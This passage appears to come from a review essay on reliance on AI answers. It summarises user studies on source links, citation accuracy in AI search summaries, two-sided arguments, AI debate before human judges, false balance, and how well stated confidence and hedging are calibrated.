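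When Theta was wrong and people opened a link, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. The choice of links may partly explain this. The researchers had asked Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, then picked three of its sources at random. The pages were real and mostly accurate, but users had to find the relevant fact themselves.

In a smaller study before their main online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT over video calls. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant believed its answer until the sources revealed the mistake. On 11 occasions, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, and on 7 of these they had checked a source. They checked sources far more often than people in the main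 experiment did, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

For links to work as a safeguard, people would have to open them when the AI is wrong. When there was no explanation, people in the main experiment opened links 28.2% of the time when Theta was right and 27.9% when it was wrong. With an explanation, the rates were 25.0% and 22.1%.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also found no detectable connection between whether a chatbot was right and whether people checked its answers, this time when they could search freely. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which supplied links and was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 visited pages other than AI tools on every question, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely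 to check.

Only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited came from the chatbot's links. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, so people who wanted to check had an easier route than following those links. Visiting more non-AI pages did not predict better answers, but this was a hard test of web reading because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict and had taken the wrong options from misleading search results.

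### Passages on the same screen

Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach by putting two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, each of which opened with one click. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. But the participants were paid, had up to five minutes for each claim and were asked to judge whether the AI was reliable, so ordinary users would probably open fewer documents.

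The AI was Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model from 2024. One group saw an explanation of its verdict, another saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty score. Across the groups, people used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that people with access to evidence can judge AI output critically, and that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have that access. But every group in their experiment had the evidence, so the results cannot show what difference it made. Participants might have resisted the wrong verdicts equally well without the documents, or these explanations might have been less persuasive than those in other studies. Testing this would require a group that received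 explanations but no documents.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants had to commit to an answer. The 36% is also hard to compare with those results because people who chose to do more research may not have known that the verdict was wrong.

In the experiment, explanations partly replaced reading. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Skipping the documents saves time if the explanation summarises them accurately, but people who skip them have no way to notice if it misrepresents them. Some participants who read both the explanation and the documents said that comparing them helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

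The researchers told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable, and withheld the sources' names so that familiar ones would not influence them. Many participants still wanted the names. Some tried to guess the sources from the writing and formatting, and treated statistics as a sign of quality. Leaving out the source therefore encourages people to judge a passage by its appearance.

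One of the two documents for the wind turbine claim was itself a fact-check, with a headline denying that the professor had made the statement. Readers who relied on that headline were accepting another organisation's verdict, and did not necessarily gain the reasons of their own that evidence is supposed to provide. Hughes's original passage or a calculation of payback time would have served that purpose better.

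Irons and colleagues gave evidence to only two of their three groups. Those groups saw either the article or the paragraphs from it that a search program had selected as the best match for the question and the AI's answer, while the third group saw only an AI explanation. Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, but the accuracy and acceptance figures imply that the groups made very different mistakes.

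| What users saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 98% | 41% |

These are approximate percentages, calculated from the group averages and the 30% share of wrong answers. People with the paragraphs caught about twice as many wrong answers as people with the explanation, but they also rejected about one in six right answers.

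One article reported that feeding predators elsewhere had cut their raids on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% of nests to 22%. The wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success instead. A reader shown a paragraph with the real figures can see this error at once.

Other errors are harder to see in an extract. When an answer listed several threats to an animal or summarised a finding, people judged it most accurately when they had the whole article. Those with only three paragraphs tended to reject such answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not cover everything in the answers. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the type of support made no detectable difference to accuracy.

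The explanation also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, perhaps without their noticing. Those who saw the explanation rated their trust in the AI at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 in the paragraph group and 4.1 in the article group. Yet they trusted the explanation itself about as much as the other groups trusted the paragraphs or the article.

These results suggest that passages help people catch errors better than explanations do, but they have two limits. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had not opened enough of the supporting material, so the results apply only to passages that people looked at. The article was also correct by definition, since the task was to check whether the AI had reported it accurately. In a real dispute, the source may be wrong, or someone may have chosen the passage to mislead.

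### Citations as a badge of authority

Critics of source links argue that people trust an answer more when it cites sources, even if they don't read them. If so, citations could make errors harder to catch.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this in March 2024 with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed its web address only when the user hovered over it.

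After the chatbot answered, the researchers searched Google for its answer and gave some participants relevant web addresses from the results. Others received random addresses from searches for other people's questions. One citation raised average trust from 7.73 to 8.10. Average trust with five citations was 8.17, which was not detectably different from trust with one.

People moved the mouse over a citation on only 9.8% of the answers that had one, and doing so showed them only the source's address. They tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers they checked this way. They may have checked because they already doubted those answers, or checking may have lowered their trust.

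Ding and colleagues state that trust rose even when the citations were random. Their analysis supports this only weakly, because trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which cancels about two thirds of the gain. But the two kinds of citation looked identical unless people moved the mouse over them, and for about nine answers in ten they did not. Most of the 0.27 points therefore probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all of these differences look more certain than they are.

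*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) is a better test of how bad citations affect trust, because the same people rated answers with valid and invalid links. The researchers replaced a valid link with a broken one in some answers and with an irrelevant one in others. Across 5,495 ratings, neither change measurably affected people's trust or their willingness to share the answer.

There are signs of the badge effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment too. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. Links still reduced overreliance, but the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

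### How often AI citations support the text

If users trust cited answers without checking them, it matters a lot whether the cited pages support those answers. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. In September 2026, they submitted about 3,600 health questions and used software to compare the statements in the overviews with the cited pages.

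After correcting for the software's errors, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements that could be checked. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

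The estimate is rough, since the software agreed with human judges on only 81 of 100 statements before the correction. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a much lower failure rate, nearly one unsupported claim in nine, and describes the cited sources as credible. The rates may differ because many of the questions Agnoli and colleagues used were long and complicated, or because one audit judged support more strictly than the other. Both rates are high enough to matter when most users don't check the sources.

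Overviews also lacked citations more often on high-risk questions, which included possible emergencies where a bad answer could delay urgent care. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions cited no sources, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

A missing or mismatched source does not make a statement false. Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to score the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements were no more accurate than the others. This weakens the argument that checking citations exposes errors, at least when judging a whole overview. Individual unsupported statements might still be more likely to be wrong, but comparing whole overviews would not show this.

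Some citation errors are hard to spot even after opening the link. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) covers AI answers about whether anyone has already studied a research question. In one test, the researchers gave six AI systems a set of papers. The systems made 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them. Someone who opened a paper cited in a rejected claim might find it relevant and have to read closely to see that the AI had overstated the match.

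If an assistant quoted the passage that is supposed to support a statement, readers could see some of these mismatches without clicking. An assistant could also check its citations before showing them. When the six systems reviewed their own claims about the papers, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests that assistants could catch many bad citations themselves, while also discarding some good ones.

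## The case for giving the arguments on both sides

An assistant that gives a verdict can leave out the passages that count against it, and a user who checks the quoted passages will find nothing wrong. A two-sided answer also gives the opposing case. Some researchers would go further and leave out the verdict, so that users have to weigh the two cases themselves.

### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two hypothetical friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and explains why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are proposing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Miller argues that AI decision aids behave like Bluster and should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

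In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely and lets the doctor choose which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against.

This approach should reduce overreliance because the doctor has no verdict to copy and must compare the options. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who did best formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. Prudence supplies that evidence, whereas an explanation of the AI's own verdict usually doesn't.

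At one of Miller's talks, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence. But the question was about difficult decisions, and Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, by people with time to explore. He expects it to take more effort and accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Many questions people ask an assistant are quick and minor, so they fall outside his proposal.

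### User studies

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. A simple statistical model had made its own prediction from six features, such as the house's age and location. For each feature, the researchers calculated how strongly it pointed to a price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this band) / P(feature | the other bands)]

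If a feature were twice as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, the ratio would be 2 and the weight would be positive, which supports "high". A negative weight counts against the band. The facts about the house came from outside the AI, but the weights came from the model itself.

| What users saw | Chose the model's answer, model wrong | Chose another answer, model right |
|---|---|---|
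| Prediction, with weights for that band | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same weights, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Weights for all three bands, prediction hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction cut overreliance by about 20 points, whichever weights people saw. Showing the weights for every band avoided most of the underreliance that hiding the prediction otherwise caused. The third group also had the best Brier score, 0.27 compared with 0.29 and 0.30. Accuracy probably rose by less than 20 points, since people who avoided the model's wrong answer could still choose the other wrong band. The model was also wrong on half the houses, which favours any format that makes people follow it less.

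A second test found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) had 375 people in Germany estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.173 for people who saw only a model's estimate, 0.185 for those who saw the evidence on both sides and 0.200 for those without help. It was 0.230 for people who had to click a button to see each side, a design suggested by Miller's emphasis on user control. These differences could all be due to chance. The model was only slightly better than unaided people, so it could not help them much, and four estimates per person give a noisy score.

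People also took longer in this experiment when they had access to the evidence. They spent about 41 seconds on each estimate when they saw only the model's estimate, 52 seconds when they could open the evidence with buttons, and 56 seconds when both sides were already on the screen. Only 63% of those with buttons opened the evidence every time.

Neither study used a chatbot. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to difficult science and mathematics exam problems. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong. One group saw each answer with arguments for and against it, whereas Miller leaves out the verdict. This group accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones, and those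 who also saw a one-sided explanation accepted 74.0% and 58.0%.

Two-sided answers improved on the bare answer in both columns without simply making people more agreeable or more suspicious. The only other format to do this was a summary of the model's reasoning, which had smaller effects. But each group had only 25 people, so differences of seven points could easily be chance. Overall accuracy with both sides was 60.4%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

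Some people also dislike having to choose. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a few participants who saw several treatment options were confused or uncomfortable when the options differed. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

### Debate before a human judge

A two-sided answer usually gives each side's arguments without its replies to the other side. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers and respond to each other over several rounds, after which a judge decides which answer is right. They wanted to help people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, and they assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

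Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They choose which answer the AI argues for, and typically give it a wrong one half the time. Consultancy therefore resembles a verdict with an explanation from an AI that is no more accurate than chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read the source text and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2024, with human judges reaching up to 88% accuracy. But when Kenton and colleagues let AI judges see the same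 information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering directly. Debate seems to help most when it brings out evidence the judge lacks, and people who consult an assistant often lack such evidence.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) extended this research from reading comprehension to real disputes in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, and recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Participants judged a claim before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which they could ask questions. Each session took about 11 minutes.

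| | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant argued the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows combine results that Rahman and colleagues give separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the participant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical participants. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream participants from 63.4% to about 56%, largely because consultants talked them out of correct answers. This happened in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debate sessions. Consultancy raised the accuracy of sceptical participants by five points, and debate's advantage over consultancy for this group could be due to chance.

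People were also less overconfident after a debate. Their Brier score was 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than giving every claim a 50% chance.

However, people were much more accurate after hearing a consultant argue for the right answer than after a debate. If the rates in the table held for a more reliable AI, one that argued for the right answer on about 70% of claims would leave people as accurate as a debate would. An ordinary assistant argues for the answer it finds most likely, rather than one drawn at random. The experiment therefore shows that debate protects people from an unreliable adviser, but not that it works better than a good one.

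Carro and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on less familiar topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about one of ten technologies, such as supersonic airliners or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Each participant judged only one claim, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

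The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may come from people dropping mistaken beliefs without gaining correct ones. Each group had about a hundred people or fewer, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

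In another condition, participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a related claim. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not distinguishable from guessing. Discussing a debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

A full debate may not be necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI propose an answer, a second AI, the critic, decide whether to agree with it, and a third, weaker AI act as judge. On code and logic problems, adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, and its opening statement provided almost all the benefit. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. If the same is true of people, an assistant could give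 its answer followed by the most serious objection it can find, without arguing for something it considers false.

### False balance

The main objection to two-sided answers is that giving both sides equal space suggests that the question is open, even when nearly all the evidence is on one side. In the wind turbine example, a reader could conclude that experts are split over whether turbines generate as much energy as it takes to build them.

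Presenting both sides can create false balance, a problem journalists have long faced. Imundo and Rapp ran three experiments on coverage of climate change. Reading a contrarian view made people think fewer experts agreed with the consensus, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert.

One remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell their audience, according to Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*. They can still quote the minority view. In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, when people read such a statement after the contrarian arguments, their perception of consensus and their own belief in climate change did not fall, and sometimes both rose.

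Other experiments found weaker effects. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports that describing how experts were divided over a claim reduced only some of the uncertainty that conflicting coverage can cause. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* describes experiments in which quoting both sides made people see a controversy even though they had been told of the consensus. Placing the statement about expert opinion last, as Imundo and Rapp did, may help, but these results don't establish that.

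The debates about COVID-19 also gave equal space to a true and a false answer, yet they made people more accurate. One likely reason is that the debaters answered each other, while news stories often quote both sides without a reply from either. The two groups may also have differed in how accurate they were to begin with. People in the COVID-19 study were wrong about more than a third of the claims, so they had room to improve, but when readers already have an accurate view of the consensus, a contrarian article can only make that view less accurate.

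A weight-of-evidence statement from an assistant is close to a verdict. Users can accept it without reading the arguments, and it may be wrong, so it brings back the risk that Miller wanted to remove. Leaving it out makes more sense when the evidence is divided than when almost all of it supports one side.

### Convincing cases for false claims

When a claim has a clear answer, asking a model for the best case on each side means asking it to defend a falsehood. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided answers reduced overreliance but made users less accurate when a one-sided explanation would have been right. Even honest evidence can support the wrong answer. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, the weights favoured "medium" and every participant chose it, but the correct answer was "high".

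Good writing is a poor guide to which side is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four AI models consistently took on 145 moral and other contentious questions, then had them argue for and against those positions. The models persuaded an AI judge more often when they defended their own position. Yet when another AI compared pairs of arguments, it rated those against the model's own position higher, especially for clarity and relevance. These questions had no correct answers and no people judged the arguments, so the result is only a reason for caution about judging by style.

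The content of an argument gives slightly better clues. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, consultants who argued for the right answer cited conflicting evidence in 52% to 56% of cases, compared with 43% to 48% for those who argued for the wrong one. Consultants on the wrong side appealed somewhat more to critical thinking. These differences are too small for a user to rely on in a single dispute.

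The weaker side is easier to recognise when it contradicts itself or leaves an important point unanswered, and Goldman suggests that novices look for these signs. The case for the wind turbine claim gives the weight of the steel but no payback time for a typical site. The case against it compares payback time with the turbine's working life. A reader who knows nothing about engineering can see that the first case never makes this comparison. If the model filled the gap with an invented payback time, the two cases would look equally complete, and the reader would need a source outside the AI to tell which was weaker.

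## The case for giving a probability

Someone who reads the arguments on both sides may still not know how strongly the evidence favours one of them. An AI assistant can express this as a single probability. Users can then judge how far to rely on the answer, which they can't do from a verdict or a list of sources. The AI that Jain and colleagues tested was much less accurate where its confidence was low, so users could use a stated probability to decide which verdicts to check.

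A probability also suits disputes that nobody can settle yet. Two people might disagree about whether a training scheme will raise wages before anyone has run a trial. A verdict would claim more than anyone knows, and no source reports the result. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) evaluates AI forecasts of the results of economic experiments. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than assuming no effect or the average effect from other papers. Decision-makers often have no trial to consult, so the paper argues that AI forecasts are useful to them if they improve on human forecasts.

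### Combining the AI's probability with one's own

Suppose a user thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true and the AI gives it 80%. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so the user's odds are 3/7 and the AI's are 4. If both would have given the claim a 50% chance before seeing any evidence, they started from odds of 1, and the AI's evidence has multiplied the odds by 4.

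If the AI's evidence is independent of the user's, the user can multiply their own odds by the same amount. Independent here means that, once we fix whether the claim is true, knowing what one of them found would not help predict what the other found. In general:

combined odds = (user's odds × AI's odds) / starting odds

This gives 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 63%.

The combined probability depends on the starting odds. If only one in five claims of this kind is true, the starting odds are 1/4 and the combined odds are 48/7, a probability of about 87%. This is higher than either estimate because both estimates, even the user's 30%, are above the starting 20%, so each reflects evidence in the claim's favour.

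The answer changes if both estimates rest on the same article. The user and the AI then disagree about what the article shows, and multiplying their odds would count the article twice. The user should settle somewhere between 30% and 80%, closer to the estimate from whichever of them reads such articles better. If the user had said 70%, independent evidence would raise the combined figure to about 90%, but a shared article would leave it between 70% and 80%.

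If the assistant has read the user's article along with a lot of other material, its 80% already takes the article into account, and a user who trusts its judgment should move all the way to 80%. A user who sees only the number can't tell which of these situations they are in, so the assistant needs to say what its estimate is based on.

### Whether the numbers deserve trust

These calculations help only if the AI's probabilities are well calibrated. Two studies from late 2026 show how much calibration varies. Sánchez (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026) asked models to read values from images of charts and tables and to give their confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026) had a model choose open mathematical problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one.

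| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5 | Charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Charts | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open problems | 61.7% | 10.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini gave almost the same confidence on the charts, although Gemini was wrong about five times as often. Fable 5 was more accurate than its stated confidence. On the open problems, the stated probabilities were about six times too high, and their Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by giving every problem 50%.

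The mathematics was a harsh test because the model picked only problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours problems whose difficulty it has underestimated. It also gave higher probabilities, more often than not, to the problems it went on to solve. Even so, the contrast with the charts shows that good calibration on one kind of question does not guarantee good calibration on another.

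Calibration alone does not make a probability useful. An assistant that is right on 80% of claims and gives 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also pair right answers with wrong ones at random and measure how often the right answer gets the higher confidence. A model whose confidence carries no information would score 50%.

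In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o, to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The stated confidence ratings ranked the right answer higher in 51% to 68% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The internal probabilities that the models assigned to their chosen options did so in 62% to 80%.

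The stated confidence predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran found the same pattern in four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In one extreme case, a model gave its confidence as 100 on more than 98% of the questions in a test. A user who reads such a number as the chance that the answer is correct is relying on something closer to a measure of how likely the model is to keep its answer.

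The confidence users perceive can differ from both the model's internal confidence and the confidence it states. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared all three using open models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by hedging words such as "probably", then stated numbers, where the models favoured multiples of five. The ranges people assigned to the hedging words did not match the models' internal confidence.

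A model's internal probabilities are not a simple remedy. Most users never see them, and they work less well when the model writes its answer freely, because they then partly measure how natural the wording is. Terranova and colleagues found that confidence differed from accuracy by an average of about 54 points for internal probabilities and 49 for hedging words, so neither was much use as a probability.

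Numbers can be better than words in some respects. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions. Asking the model for a number, rather than telling it to hedge if unsure, reduced the average gap from 34 to 29 points on the first set but raised it from 21 to 32 and from 23 to 33 on the other two. However, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the hedges did on the first set, and better on the other two.

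Larger models can do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which could only be answered by guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, while random guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, which scored 0.367. The scores varied widely between models, but a single volunteer is weak evidence of how AI compares with people.

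Developers can also correct the numbers. If a model has been right on 84% of the past answers to which it gave a 98% probability, the assistant can display 84% on similar questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) recommends this kind of statistical correction for AI forecasts, along with averaging several independent runs. The correction would help with the mathematical problems, where the model's higher probabilities gave some indication of which answers were right, but it can't help when a model gives the same number to right and wrong answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, points out that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, so developers would also have to redo the correction for new models.

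### What users do with stated confidence

Most assistants give an answer without a probability, so users have to infer the AI's confidence from its writing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, all now superseded, and estimated the chance that each was right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. People also mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

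Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short ones and bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People became more confident in the answers with each increase in length, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that explains its doubts at length could therefore make users more confident in a doubtful answer.

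People's estimates followed the models' accuracy more closely when the hedges matched the models' internal confidence. The researchers had given participants wording at three levels of certainty, whatever the models' confidence, and then picked out the cases where the two happened to match.

Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. A user who learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which of the other three options is correct. A true-or-false dispute has only one alternative, but an assistant that gives the verdict it considers more likely will still assign that verdict a probability above 50%. The user needs other information, from memory or a search, to improve on that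 verdict.

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023 and were allowed to search. Most of them saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search assistant, and half of those answers were wrong. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

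First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. People without any AI did at least as well as either group, at 74.2%.

| What users saw | Users' accuracy, AI right | Users' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
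| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The improvement therefore came from people being more cautious in general, which helps when an AI is wrong half the time. People who saw first-person hedges also seemed to catch more errors in the unhedged answers. Based on that group's results, random hedges would lower accuracy if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. Hedging mainly the wrong answers should work better, but the experiment did not test this.

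Later work with a model's own confidence scores has been less encouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used a similar design with 192 people and eight medical questions. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and half were again wrong. Participants who saw no uncertainty were 65.7% accurate, compared with 61.7% for those who saw a single score for the whole answer, 64.6% for those who saw a score for each reasoning step, and 64.8% for those who saw each word shaded according to the model's uncertainty. The differences were not significant.

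Some displays had unhelpful effects. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scoring each step made people less likely to open a link (31.8% compared with 55.7%) or search the web (24.7% compared with 34.2%). One participant in that group saw no need to check because the AI seemed to "summarize all key information". A detailed display of doubt may give people the impression that the answer has already been checked.

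Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test realistic confidence scores, so they did not select answers for the quality of their scores. Realistic scores are often too high when the model is wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence against showing a weak model's raw confidence, but well-calibrated scores might have helped.

Users may also need to know what to do about a doubtful statement. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a system that also explained why a passage was doubtful and suggested how to respond. The 18 participants checked long AI answers more efficiently with the second system and found the work less demanding. The study was small, and because the system added several features at once, it is unclear which of them helped.

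AI has been outperforming people at forecasting geopolitical events, according to work cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. But people who see a better forecaster's numbers will not necessarily make better forecasts themselves. Adjusting such a forecast, like overruling a verdict, helps only when the person knows something the AI missed or misjudged.

### Words, numbers and trust

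Words such as "likely" sound natural, but people interpret them differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Few writers would expect the last three phrases to produce such different rates.

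Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten speakers of each of seven languages to give a lowest and highest confidence for hedged answers. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain phrases higher than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers rated the most certain phrases lower. GPT-5 mini had written the phrases separately in each language, so some of these differences may come from the phrases themselves.

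Disagreement was also common within English. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and kept only the 12,762 that fell within one standard deviation of the average their most reliable raters gave at each level of confidence. Some raters were careless, but even careful readers would struggle to agree on what many of these sentences meant.

A model can also describe a probability with the wrong words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models, which included GPT-5.4, usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again. But they did not reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities, even when the researchers supplied the probability directly.

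Numbers avoid this step, but people misread them too, and could misread the "31% certainty" that Warren and colleagues displayed beside a verdict. An assistant can reduce the risk by stating in a full sentence what the number refers to. In its design guidance, Microsoft suggests wording such as "I am 60% confident that…" and advises developers to test it with their own users, because attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. Expressions of doubt also need clear wording, since GPT-3.5's unsure replies may have led readers to believe false headlines in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

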